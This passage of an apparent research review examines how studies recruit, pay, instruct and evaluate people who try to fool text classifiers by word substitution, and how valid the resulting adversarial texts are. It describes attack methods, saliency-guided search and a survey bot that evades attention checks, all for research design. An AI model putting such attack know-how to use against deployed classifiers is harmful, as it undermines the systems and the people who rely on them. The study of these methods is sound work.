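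*Beat the AI* also paid a flat rate, USD 2.00 for a task in which workers wrote up to five questions that the model got wrong. Workers earned the same for fewer questions, particularly on short passages, so writing fewer was the quickest way to raise their hourly wage. The rate also stayed the same when the researchers introduced stronger models. Based on average completion times, it came to about USD 13 an hour against the weakest of the three models and about USD 10 against the other two. The threat of losing their qualification, rather than a bonus, gave workers a reason to keep their questions valid.

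For *Adversarial NLI*, in which people wrote statements meant to fool a model, Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds got harder. They also paid a bonus for each statement that fooled the model, provided other people confirmed the writer's label. The model's label differed from the writer's on 18.5% of all statements, but only about half of these (9.5% of all statements) were verified as model errors. A bonus for verified successes evidently doesn't prevent invalid ones, but it does avoid paying extra for them.

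Verification can make careful edits pay better than careless ones, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a careless edit to a review fools the model 80% of the time but keeps the label in only 40% of those cases, while a careful edit fools it 45% of the time and keeps the label in 90% of those cases. If every changed prediction earns a dollar, the careless edit earns 80 cents on average and the careful one 45. If only verified successes earn the dollar, the careless edit earns 32 cents and the careful one about 41.

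*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a bonus scheme that worked badly. The researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong, such as hate speech labelled harmless. Base pay was tiny (one cent for five pages in the first version), and each misclassified page earned up to 50 cents. In the first version, workers had to wait minutes or hours for other people to judge their pages, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then added immediate feedback from the classifier and provisional points, which turned into money after a human check.

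Workers soon found that the easiest way to earn those points was to submit harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because hate speech is rare. Attenberg and colleagues mainly wanted hate speech that it had missed. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. The researchers responded by making each type of error a separate task, which let them reject irrelevant pages quickly. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that a page it got wrong with near certainty earned the full 50 cents and a borderline mistake earned much less.

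With the final design, 27% of the pages that workers submitted in the hate speech task exposed an error. When people checked a sample of pages drawn from across the classifier's range of confidence scores, they found errors in 9%. The classifier had been fully confident in its answer for a quarter of the errors that the workers found. But the two rates come from different methods, searching for errors and checking a sample, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the bonus.

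| Study | Base pay | Bonus | Easiest way to earn more per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues (2021) | USD 12.40 per session | None described | Finish sooner |
| *Beat the AI* | USD 2.00 per task | None described | Write fewer questions |
| *Adversarial NLI* | Standard rate, higher in later rounds | For model errors that other people verified | Write statements that fool the model and convince verifiers |
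| *Beat the Machine*, final version | 1 cent for the basic task | Up to 50 cents per verified error, more if the model was confident | Find pages that the model gets confidently wrong |

A bonus tied to the model's confidence would work badly for word substitution. After changing the prediction, an attacker could earn more by swapping further words to raise the model's confidence in the wrong label, and each extra swap risks making the review less natural. A fixed bonus for each verified success is safer, on top of base pay that covers a realistic estimate of the time. It also makes the human task more like TextFooler's search, which stops once the label has changed. Workers should know about the bonus and the check before they start, because otherwise neither can affect how they work.

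None of these studies isolates the effect of pay, because they also differ in task, model and workers. *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) lists how to motivate people to find a model's weaknesses among three under-explored themes. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign workers to flat pay or to a bonus for verified successes, keep average earnings equal, and compare the valid success rates.

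### What to record about each attacker

The 2021 dataset contains no information about the attackers' language proficiency, experience with similar tasks or general cognitive ability. Mozes and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2022 paper and suggest studying whether such differences affect a person's ability to create valid adversarial examples. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the failures were spread evenly, which would suggest that the task is hard for everyone, or came mainly from people with a limited English vocabulary, in which case a different sample might have done much better.

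A short vocabulary test would be more useful than asking people to rate their own English. First language is worth recording too, but it shouldn't be used as a filter without evidence, since two of the three people on Romero Diaz and colleagues' team had learned English as a second language. The team suspected it did better on subjects its members knew. They fooled the model with all four questions about science and 8 of 23 about sports, but these counts are too small to be strong evidence. For film reviews, a question or two about how often the person watches films and reads reviews would be enough to gauge familiarity with the subject.

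Researchers should also ask whether each participant has tried to fool a language model before, and record their active working time, the order in which they attacked the texts, and any tools they used, such as a thesaurus. They should report how many people started but gave up. In a task that takes an hour or two, the people who finish are likely to be more patient than those who leave, and perhaps better at the task.

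### When the human attacker may be a language model

Participants who use a chatbot can submit good work, so they are harder to catch than the cheats in *Beat the Machine*, who submitted junk that a human judge could spot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model to summarise a text when they weren't told whether this was allowed. Asking people not to use one and making it more laborious, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The experiments date from 2023, so the share today may be quite different.

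Software can also replace a person entirely. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that answers online surveys while keeping up a consistent made-up identity. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the simple questions that researchers include to catch bots and careless participants. This result does not show how many paid participants use such a program. A record of 1,000 approved tasks is little protection either, since the owner of a real account can run the software.

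The 2021 experiment predates ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, so participants' use of language models is unlikely to have affected its results. The problem is most serious for studies that compare people with a language model, as Pfründer and colleagues did in 2026. Suppose people working alone fool a classifier on 50% of texts and a language model fools it on 80%. If 30% of the supposedly human attempts come from such a model, the measured human rate rises to 59% and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, making people and models look more alike than they are.

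Bonuses give attackers more reason to get help from a chatbot. Checking that the label is preserved won't catch this, since a chatbot's synonym may be valid. Programs that try to recognise machine-written text would have almost no such text to analyse when an attacker has changed seven words in somebody else's review.

The best remaining evidence is how participants work. A person searching for a substitute will usually try a word, look at the model's confidence, and try another. Someone copying from a chatbot may leave the page, come back, and enter several good replacements in quick succession. With participants' consent, the interface can record pasting, changes of window and the time between edits. These patterns don't prove copying, since people also leave the page to use a thesaurus or answer the door, and a program could imitate human pauses. It would be sensible to decide before the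 study which patterns lead to exclusion, and to report the results with and without the suspicious cases.

Researchers should tell participants which tools they may use and ask afterwards which they used, promising that an honest answer won't affect their pay. The most convincing check is to have a smaller group do the same task under supervision, in a room or on a video call, on computers without access to a chatbot. If the online group did much better than the supervised one, outside help would be one likely reason, though being watched might also make people more cautious. Randomly assigning participants to the two settings would at least rule out differences between the people in each group.

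## Instructions, rules and the attack interface

Few crowdworkers have tried to fool a classifier by swapping single words, so researchers have to teach them the task before measuring how well they do it. Mozes and colleagues taught it in four steps, with four reviews per participant at each step. They compared only the results from the last step with those of the algorithms.

| Task | What participants did | Result |
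|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote a review with a given sentiment | Model predicted that sentiment for 90% |
| 2 | Wrote an adversarial review from scratch | Model misclassified 80% |
| 3 | Swapped any words in an existing review | Prediction changed for 86% |
| 4 | Swapped words while preserving meaning and grammar | Prediction changed for 49% |

The 90% in the first task is the share of reviews for which the model's prediction matched the intended sentiment, not an attack success rate. The prediction differed for the other one in ten, even though nobody was trying to fool the model and participants could press a button to see its prediction before submitting. Some of the 80% in the second task may therefore be errors the model would have made anyway.

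### The fall from 86% to 49%

The third and fourth tasks used the same screen and the same kind of text, but only the fourth had a rule about meaning and grammar. Mozes and colleagues interpret the fourth task's lower success rate as a sign that the rule makes attacks harder. The rule very likely does have that effect, but the 37-point gap is a poor measure of its size.

All participants did the tasks in the same order. Practice on the third task should have helped them with the fourth, which would hide part of the rule's effect. But they had also worked through 12 reviews by then, and tired people probably settle for less, which would exaggerate the effect. Mozes and colleagues picked reviews at random and don't make clear whether a participant saw the same four in both tasks. If the reviews were different, chance differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain a gap this large across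 some 170 reviews per task. If they were the same, participants began the last task already knowing which words affected the model.

A bigger problem is that a changed prediction in the third task isn't necessarily an error. Participants could replace "dreadful" with "wonderful", which can change the correct label too. We don't know how often this happened, because raters judged the reviews from the second and fourth tasks but not the third. In the fourth task, about 28% of attempts both changed the prediction and kept the sentiment. If a third of the changed predictions in the third task had also kept the sentiment, the valid success rate there would have been about 28% as well. The rule would then have prevented many invalid attacks without making valid ones less common.

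A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same practice, randomly assign people to attack with or without the rule, and have raters judge both sets of texts. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) describes a similar plan for a study of four attack methods. The plan was to shuffle the texts and vary the order of the methods, but also to have participants finish the two simpler methods first, as training. These aims conflict, so a separate warm-up that doesn't count towards the results would be better for training.

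### What the attacker sees

In the third and fourth tasks of the 2021 experiment, the screen shows the model's initial and current predictions and a review with its words coloured by saliency. Participants change individual words and submit the new version, which Mozes and colleagues call an iteration. The screen immediately shows the model's new label and confidence, along with a message if the prediction hasn't changed yet. Participants can undo and redo their changes and switch off the colours. They must submit at least 15 iterations before moving on to the next review. Each participant's four reviews are ordered from shortest to longest.

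The software has to enforce the restriction to single-word edits, because a person can easily break it. In an example from You and Lowd, the original sentence mentions "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink", and an algorithm replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate". A person, seeing which part of the text mattered, wrote "Pabst cheap beer" instead. This fools the model and reads far better, but it replaces two words with one, which TextFooler isn't allowed to do. An interface can prevent this by giving each original word its own slot that accepts exactly one word.

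Seeing the model's confidence update live changes the task more than any other feature. It lets people search by trial and error, much as TextFooler does, instead of having to guess in advance what will mislead the model. This makes the comparison with algorithms fairer, but the success rate then measures a person's persistence with feedback as well as their sense of what might confuse a classifier, because someone with no theory of the model could succeed by trying enough synonyms.

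Researchers could separate the two by withholding the feedback from some participants. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) used this kind of comparison to study training data. Some workers wrote examples without a model, some saw the predictions of a fixed model, and others saw those of a model retrained after each round. A study of word substitution would need only the first two conditions, perhaps with a third group that sees the label but not the confidence. If people did almost as well without feedback, they would evidently know something about what fools a classifier. If they did much worse, most of the success with feedback would come from searching.

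Saliency colours help people decide where to search. In a negative review, they will probably draw attention to words such as "dreadful" and "boring", which are also the hardest to replace without changing the sentiment. The colours could therefore raise the attack success rate while lowering the share of valid attacks. They also give attackers information that takes extra queries to calculate.

Help of this kind can make attackers much faster. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a classifier that detects when a character gets hurt in the next sentence of a story. Contractors tried to write injuries that it would miss. With a plain interface, each success took them 20 minutes on average. It took 13 minutes with an interface that highlighted the most influential words and offered a menu of substitutes, sorted by how much they lowered the classifier's score.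 Against a version that the researchers had hardened with earlier attacks, the tools cut the time from 44 minutes to 26. The interface combined highlighting with the menu, so these times don't show how much highlighting helps on its own.

You and Lowd tried to separate the two kinds of help. Their interface has a manual mode that shows only the model's prediction, a mode with saliency colours, and a mode with an algorithm's suggested substitutes for up to five words. In a pilot with 532 adversarial examples, the manual mode had the lowest success rate, while people with either kind of help came close to the automated attacks. But You and Lowd were the only participants and also scored the quality of the examples, so the pilot mainly shows that the software works.

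The option to switch off the colours makes the 2021 results harder to interpret. Mozes and colleagues don't report how many participants switched them off, and their 2022 paper acknowledges that they can't be certain whether people used the colours. People who switch them off may differ from those who don't, for example in confidence or experience. Randomly assigning participants to a coloured or plain screen would measure the effect of the colours directly.

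Undo lets a person reverse a bad swap, which a greedy algorithm can't do. Participants could also have used it to remove unnecessary swaps, but they had no particular reason to. The successful versions that Mozes and colleagues kept therefore include any unnecessary swaps made before the prediction changed. In the review about naps, the attacker also changed "trouble sleeping" to "difficulty resting", "nap" to "break", "neat" to "clever" and "sweet" to "delightful". Some of the seven swaps in this review may have been unnecessary, since three of the algorithms needed only one. After a successful attack, the interface could restore each original word in turn, check whether the attack still works, and offer the successful version with the fewest swaps. For seven swaps, one round of checks would take seven queries.

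### The minimum of 15 iterations

Mozes and colleagues tried different minimums and found 15 submitted versions per review suitable, though they don't explain why. For four reviews, each person must submit at least 60 versions. The minimum stops people from giving up after two or three attempts, but it may also lead them to make edits just to reach the required number.

The minimum of 15 queries seems to have influenced behaviour. Among attacks that kept the sentiment, successful ones took an average of 10.9 queries, which is below the minimum presumably because the count stops at the first changed prediction. Unsuccessful ones took an average of 17.5, which suggests that many people stopped almost as soon as they were allowed to. Some of them might have succeeded with ten more attempts, so the 49% partly depends on where Mozes and colleagues set the minimum.

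The 2022 analysis found that the average change in confidence was larger in the first few iterations and seemed to drop sharply after the sixth. People may have started making filler edits at that point, or they may have used up their best ideas. The average alone isn't enough to tell which, but a log of the time spent on each edit might be, since filler edits are probably quick.

Other studies have used different stopping rules. In the Quizbowl project, Wallace and colleagues set no time limit and let writers give up and submit a question that didn't fool the system. Pfründer and colleagues required one attempt, allowed ten, and ended the task at the first changed prediction. The second rule is easier to reproduce with an algorithm, and it gives people no reason to keep editing a text that already fools the model. But ten attempts may be too few for single-word swaps, because one swap changes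 much less than the full rewrites in that study. A word-substitution study could set a higher maximum and include a give-up button to measure how many failures came from people stopping early.

Sorting the reviews by length gives participants an easy start, but it also means they are more practised and more tired when they reach the longer reviews. If success falls on the fourth review, longer texts could be harder to attack, or participants could be tired after working for an hour and a half. If success stays level, practice may be offsetting the effect of length. Random order would solve this, with a short practice review at the beginning for anyone who needs an easy start.

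### Writing a rule that people can follow

An instruction to "preserve the meaning" leaves attackers to decide whether a change goes too far, when they want the change to be acceptable. For example, "simplest" may seem a better substitute for "dullest" to an attacker who has just seen it change the classifier's prediction.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* gives some idea of how unreliable this judgement is. Contractors could submit a text only if the classifier's score had fallen below a threshold and they believed that the text contained an injury. Human labellers checked the 1,492 training examples from the round in which contractors had no highlighting or menu, and marked only 46% as containing an injury. The labellers could also answer "unsure", so not all the others were clear mistakes. The contractors tended to write borderline cases, particularly against the more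 robust classifiers. Members of the research team wrote much clearer injuries with the same tools, so clear examples were still possible.

Another weakness of the rule in the 2021 experiment was that it didn't match the later check. Attackers had to preserve meaning and grammar, while raters judged sentiment and naturalness. "One of the neatest movies" breaks the attackers' rule but passes the sentiment check. Researchers who care about the label should ask attackers for exactly what the raters will judge. They could write, for example, "Someone who reads only your version must still think that the reviewer disliked the film." If the meaning of each sentence matters too, researchers should give it a separate rule and rating.

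Pfründer and colleagues gave a more detailed instruction. Participants had to keep the core facts, events or overall claim of a statement recognisable, and a list of things not to do included changing a grandmother's age at death from 76 to 765 and adding an abduction by aliens. These examples rule out absurd edits, which few people would have thought acceptable anyway, but don't help with plausible edits that slightly change the meaning. Raters still found that the human rewrites fitted a summary of the original less well than the original did, and the researchers removed 70 of the 293 human attempts that had passed the attention checks.

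Examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden substitutions would be more useful. For film reviews, researchers could show that "a boring film" may become "a tedious film" but not "a quiet film", and explain why. Attackers may copy the examples, so the words in them shouldn't appear in the reviews under attack. A language model doing the same task should receive the same examples.

Some communities already share a standard for what makes a good example, but crowdworkers who edit film reviews do not. Wallace and colleagues recruited experienced Quizbowl players, who knew what a difficult but fair question looks like, to write adversarial questions. When other players tried 60 of these questions and 60 ordinary ones, they answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

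### Ways to enforce the rule

A *comprehension test* checks whether people understand the rule before they start. The attention checks in Pfründer and colleagues' study covered what the label and confidence meant, how many attempts were available, and what the goal of the task was. The correct answer to the last question was to change the AI's prediction, and it did not mention meaning. A participant could therefore answer everything correctly and still ignore the main condition. A better test would have participants identify which of several altered reviews with known ratings follow the rule. This would catch misunderstandings, but it can't stop someone who understands the rule from bending it.

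A *live check* prevents violations while people work, if software can measure what the rule requires. In the 2026 study, the interface checked that people stayed within 20 words of the original length, and every human attack complied. For the language model, the maximum was enforced automatically but the minimum appeared only in the prompt, and 52 of its 330 attack sequences included a version that was too short. People and language models may differ in how well they follow instructions, but these results still suggest that researchers should build rules into the interface wherever they can.

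Meaning is much harder to check than length. A similarity score has the same flaws as the algorithms' filters, and people would learn to satisfy the score instead of a reader. It is still worth testing as a separate condition, mainly because people and algorithms would then face exactly the same constraint. A live grammar checker would not flag "simplest", and it should flag only errors that the attacker has introduced, because the one that Mozes and colleagues used found almost 11 errors in the average unaltered review.

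*Payment after validation*, such as a bonus for each verified success, gives attackers a reason to obey the rule but requires extra ratings. According to Kiela and colleagues, adversarial examples will probably cost more to collect as models become more robust, because fewer attempts succeed. You and Lowd planned to double the pay of the three participants whose examples other people judged best. With about 54 participants, though, most would probably see little chance of winning.

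A cheaper addition would be to ask attackers to rate the sentiment of each text after they submit it, before the model's prediction appears. They wouldn't yet know whether the edit had worked, so they would have less reason to persuade themselves that it was acceptable. This can't replace independent raters, but it would help separate honest misjudgements from deliberate violations. If attackers rate an edited text as still clearly negative and raters find it positive, the rule or the training needs improving. If both find it positive, the attacker knowingly broke the rule.

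The most sensible design for a new word-substitution study combines a rule phrased as a question about the reader's judgement, borderline examples, a comprehension test on other borderline cases, and payment for validated successes. None of the four requires software to judge meaning. Their effects are largely untested for this task, so it would be worth giving a random group of participants the plain instruction to preserve the meaning and comparing their valid success rate with that of the other participants.

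### What to log and publish

Mozes and colleagues published the data from their 2021 experiment, including the order in which people replaced words, and this made their 2022 analysis possible. Wallace and colleagues also saved each question's edit history and used it to find recurring failures of the model and to study how the highlighting guided writers. A new study should log at least the following:

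| What to log | What others could then find out |
|---|---|
| Every submitted version, with its time, label and confidence | How success grows with the number of attempts, and where filler edits begin |
| Every undo, redo and word typed but not submitted | Which substitutes people considered and rejected |
| The saliency of each word on screen, and whether the colours were on | Whether the colours influenced the choice of words |
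| The order and length of the reviews | Whether practice, fatigue or length explains a change in success |
| The attacker's own sentiment rating | Whether invalid attacks were mistakes or deliberate |
| The reason for stopping (success, limit reached or gave up) | How many failures came from people stopping early |
| A random code for each attacker | Whether a few people account for most of the successes |

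The published data should include failed attacks and texts that raters rejected. Dyrmishi (2023) released 25,283 altered texts and the participants' questionnaire answers from a study of how people perceive adversarial text. Researchers can use this data to reanalyse the judgements, but not to learn what distinguishes a successful attack from a failed one, because all the altered texts are successful attacks. Individual ratings should be public too, because an average of 3 can mean that everyone was unsure or that raters disagreed completely.

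Researchers should also publish the exact instructions, the interface code and the prompts for any language model, as Pfründer and colleagues did. They should release the trained target model too. When Mozes and colleagues ran Genetic on the same 170 reviews against another RoBERTa model trained on film reviews, its success rate was 42.9% instead of 38.2%. Some of that difference may come from the attack's random choices, but without the original model, nobody can check its prediction for a word the attackers never tried.

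## Checking that an altered text is still valid

After the attacks, researchers know which altered texts fooled the target model, but not which of them are valid. "Valid" can refer to four different properties, and studies sometimes measure one and draw conclusions about another.

*Label preservation* means that readers still give the text its original label. *Sameness of meaning* is stricter, because readers must get the same information from the altered text as from the original. *Grammaticality* means that the attack added no grammatical errors to any already in the original. *Naturalness* is how much the text reads like ordinary human writing.

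*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) discusses a film review containing the sentence "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" as a synonym in the sense of pushing for something. The table adds two made-up changes, and its judgements are rough.

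| Altered sentence | Label | Meaning | Grammar | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I highly commend it | Kept | Kept | Correct | A little stiff |
| I highly urge it | Probably kept | Changed | Correct | Odd |
| I highly recommends it | Kept | Kept | Wrong | Could be a typing error |
| I never recommend it | Changed | Changed | Correct | Natural |

The unaltered review about naps contains the ungrammatical clause "the only neat thing about this movie are the electric planes", but raters still found the review natural. Genetic changed "pop in this movie" to "dad in this movie". Raters found the altered review unnatural but about as negative as the original.

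### What readers notice in machine-altered text

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, a 2023 survey of 378 people, provides the best evidence on how a text can have some of these properties without others. Participants saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and chose a sentiment for each. They also said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones, so readers do notice the changes. They gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

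The results differ a lot between attacks. Participants suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts but still labelled 85.9% of them correctly, which is not significantly worse than for unaltered texts. They suspected only 50.6% of BAE's texts but labelled just 55.4% of them correctly, not much better than chance. This is probably because BAE's substitutes come from BERT and are fluent but sometimes opposite in meaning.

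The researchers deliberately spread the sample over different amounts of editing, up to 40% of the words, and no text was longer than 50 words, so these averages don't describe typical output. An attack that changes a few words in a long review probably disturbs readers less.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate 100 word substitutions from each of four attacks. Workers saw the original and altered text fragments, with the changed word highlighted, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

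Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks consist entirely of acceptable substitutions:

*P*(valid attack) ≈ Σ *p*(*i*) × *v*ⁱ

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that changed *i* words, and *v* is the share of substitutions that workers accepted. If *v* is 24%, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is about 6%, and with three about 1.4%. The average estimate over all the attacks was around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The paper therefore claims that between 96% and 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

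The formula treats substitutions as independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is wrong. They argue that this assumption probably makes the estimate too generous, partly because readers who accept each change separately may reject a text that contains several. But good substitutions may also cluster, for example in texts whose important words have many synonyms. At the extreme, 24% of the attacks would contain only acceptable substitutions and the rest only unacceptable ones, so 24% would be valid however many words they changed. Asking people to compare whole texts would have made the assumption unnecessary.

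The two studies used different texts and models, but their results for TextFooler don't really conflict. They mostly reflect the questions that people answered.

| Question | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|
| Is the text positive or negative? (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*) | 85.9% given the correct label |
| Did a person write it, or did a computer alter it? (same study) | 61.5% suspected |
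| Did the changes introduce grammar errors? (same study) | Yes for 50.5% |
| Did each change preserve the meaning of its passage? (Hauser and colleagues) | Yes throughout for an estimated 4% of successful attacks |

Replacing "dullest" with "neatest" would almost certainly fail Hauser and colleagues' test, yet raters still found that review negative. To judge whether a sentiment classifier made a mistake, we need to know whether readers still see the original sentiment. The estimate of 4% matters more for judging whether these algorithms really substitute synonyms.

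Chiang and Lee studied why substituted words often fail to preserve meaning. They examined 26,600 words replaced in 4,140 news texts by PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. Only about 20% of the new words were synonyms for the original word in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms for another of its senses. Attacks that don't use WordNet had even worse candidates. On average, only 0.22 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding were WordNet synonyms in the right sense. For BERT's 30 best guesses for a blank, the average was 0.08.

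These counts are probably too harsh, because WordNet lists fairly strict synonyms. Chiang and Lee treat being a WordNet synonym as a minimum requirement for a substitute, and they did not ask people to judge the many candidates that failed it. Some of those words may work well in their sentences.

### The wording of the question

Earlier studies often asked people whether the original and the altered text were similar. Morris and colleagues objected that readers may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. They therefore asked directly whether the changes preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues add that workers who compare two long documents probably won't look for the details, so researchers should show them the passages that changed.

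Highlighting the changed words suits a question about meaning, but it would distort answers about labels or naturalness. People normally read a review without a second version beside it, and a highlighted word will look suspicious to almost anyone. The most sensible order is to show the altered text alone and ask for its label and naturalness, then show the original and ask about meaning. The 2023 survey used roughly this order, though with different texts in its later parts.

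*PromptRobust* (2023) reports a favourable result from a small check of attacks on the written instructions that people give to language models. Five volunteers judged whether 100 altered instructions still meant the same as the originals, and found at least 85% acceptable. The researchers had tuned the attacks to preserve meaning, which may explain some of the difference from Hauser and colleagues' results. The volunteers were also judging whole instructions, which probably makes small changes easier to overlook.

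### How many attacks survive a strict check

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used 14 attack methods, some of which change words and some whole sentences, to build a test set for language models. Five people labelled each candidate text, and it stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the original label. About 10% of the candidates were kept.

The voting rule alone can't explain the loss. If each person labelled texts correctly 88.8% of the time, as in the 2023 survey, and their mistakes were independent, about 90% of valid texts would pass. But an automatic step had already selected candidates that fooled several models. This also favours invalid texts, because an edit that changes the true label should change every good model's prediction. The attacks' raw output may therefore have been valid more often than the 10% figure suggests.

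All of these findings concern attacks published by 2021, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that an attack using synonyms from a language model did significantly better than older attacks when people and GPT-4 judged the results. The result is plausible because a language model can take into account the sense in which a word is used, but it was reported by the people who designed the attack.

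*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that has access only to the target model's predicted label, not its confidence. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts from each of five attacks on two film-review datasets. For long IMDb reviews, the volunteers labelled 90.6% of LBA's texts correctly. For short reviews, which averaged 20 words, they labelled 70.4% of LBA's texts correctly, and between 62.8% and 67.5% for the other four attacks. This is probably because a long review has many other clues to its sentiment when a few words change, while a single sentence may contain only one. Guo and colleagues don't report how accurately the volunteers labelled the original texts, so the attacks may not have caused all of the errors.

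### The rating stage of the 2021 experiment

For the 2021 experiment, Mozes and colleagues recruited attackers on Mechanical Turk and raters on Prolific, a website for research participants. One group of 120 people rated sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and another 120 rated naturalness on a similar scale. Because the groups were separate, looking for strange sentences could not lower anyone's sentiment ratings.

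Each person rated 30 texts, chosen at random from the 170 original reviews, the five altered versions of each and the 172 adversarial reviews that participants had written from scratch. Mozes and colleagues aimed for three ratings per text and report an average of 3.55. Since the 1,192 texts included six versions of each of the 170 reviews, a random 30 would contain, on average, one or two pairs of versions of the same review. A rater who recognised a review might remember the original wording or suspect tampering. Mozes and colleagues don't mention a safeguard against this, whereas the 2023 survey excluded such pairs when participants judged texts alone.

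The pay may also have encouraged skimming, and someone who skims a long review can easily miss the one substitution that matters. Raters received GBP 1.50 for 30 texts. If the reviews had the average IMDb length of about 215 words, reading them all at 240 words a minute would take 27 minutes, making the pay about GBP 3.30 an hour. Prolific participants in the 2023 survey received an average of GBP 9.89 an hour for reading much shorter texts.

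Mozes and colleagues averaged the sentiment ratings for each text, treating an average below 3.0 as negative and one above 3.0 as positive. They counted the label as preserved if this sentiment matched the true label. On the unaltered reviews, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the true labels (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.92), so the raters were generally good at recognising the sentiment of ordinary reviews. This doesn't show how well they judged altered reviews, which are harder. The share of unaltered reviews with an average on the correct side of 3.0 would also have been easier to interpret than a correlation.

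With three ratings, one person can decide the outcome. Ratings of 2, 3 and 3 average 2.67, so the text counts as negative. If the first rater had chosen 4 instead of 2, the average would be 3.33 and the text would count as positive.

Mozes and colleagues dropped the 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3.0. These were about 7% of all the texts and probably not a random sample, since a successful attack may well leave a review's sentiment unclear. Suppose raters find that 50 of an attacker's 100 successful texts kept their label, 35 changed it and 15 were tied. Dropping the ties gives a preserved share of 59% (50 of 85), while counting them as failures gives 50%. The paper doesn't break the ties down by attacker, so we can't tell whether dropping them favoured people or algorithms. A new study should report both figures or have more people rate the tied texts.

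### Which version the raters see

Raters saw only one of an attacker's versions of each review. This was the first version that changed the classifier's prediction or, if none did, the version with the lowest classifier confidence in the correct label.

Taking the first success makes sense because TextFooler also stops there, and because doing so excludes any later filler edits. But TextFooler picks the closest match among the candidates that work, whereas a person is judged on the first working word they try. For example, someone might change the prediction on the fifth version by replacing "awful" with "intense", then discover on the ninth that "dire" also works. Raters see only "intense" and may decide that the review no longer sounds negative. The results would then include an invalid attack even though the log contains a valid one.

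For failed attacks, the rule often picks a heavily edited version, because the classifier's confidence tends to fall as more words change. Comparing the naturalness of successful and failed attacks therefore often means comparing an attacker's first success with one of their most heavily edited failures.

Researchers could let human attackers nominate their best successful version of a review and have raters judge it alongside their first successful version. Researchers shouldn't have raters judge every successful version and count the attack on a review as valid if any version passes, unless they do the same for the algorithms. Otherwise, an attacker who submitted ten successful versions would have ten chances to pass, including by a rater's mistake, while an algorithm that stops at its first success would have one.

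### The valid success rate

The ratings and the model's predictions together give the measure that matters most for label preservation:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successful attacks that keep their label

If an attacker fools the model on 100 of 200 reviews and 60 of those keep their label, the valid success rate is 50% × 60% = 30%.

The second factor, the share of texts that keep their label, must be calculated from successful attacks only. Failed attacks tend to keep the label more often, because an edit that reverses the sentiment will usually also change the prediction. If 90 of the 100 failed attacks in this example kept their label, the share for all 200 texts would be 75%, which would inflate the valid success rate to 37.5%.

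Researchers who also require naturalness can multiply the valid success rate by the share of valid successes that raters find natural enough. They need to set the threshold for "natural enough" before seeing the results. They should also report each factor separately, because an attacker who often fools the model, but mostly with invalid edits, can have the same valid success rate as one who rarely fools it but makes valid edits.

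### What automatic checks miss

Mozes and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, instead of asking people. They ignored capitalisation errors because all the reviews were in lower case. They then compared the average number of errors for each attacker and counted how often an altered review had more errors than its original.

LanguageTool misses many of the errors that word substitution causes. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and changed verb forms by a rule that always produces an error. On average, they altered 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors. This also affects TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, which used LanguageTool as a filter. Its high similarity threshold favours other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", because their vectors are closer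 to the original word's than those of real synonyms are. LanguageTool then often fails to flag the wrong form.

Participants in the 2023 survey compared altered texts with their originals and reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of the altered texts. The LanguageTool software found errors of any kind in only 17.7% of the altered texts.

The survey's conclusion that grammar errors don't make a text seem less natural may result from reading the answers backwards. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules. Participants suspected 44.6% of the texts that got a "yes" and 73.0% of those that got a "no". The paper treats "yes" as a report of errors, but going by the question, "no" should mean that the participant saw errors. This would also explain why reported errors seemed to become rarer as attacks changed more words, and why BERT-Attack had the lowest share of texts with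 reported errors (23.7%) but the highest share with added errors (55.4%). The published answers could be used to check this.

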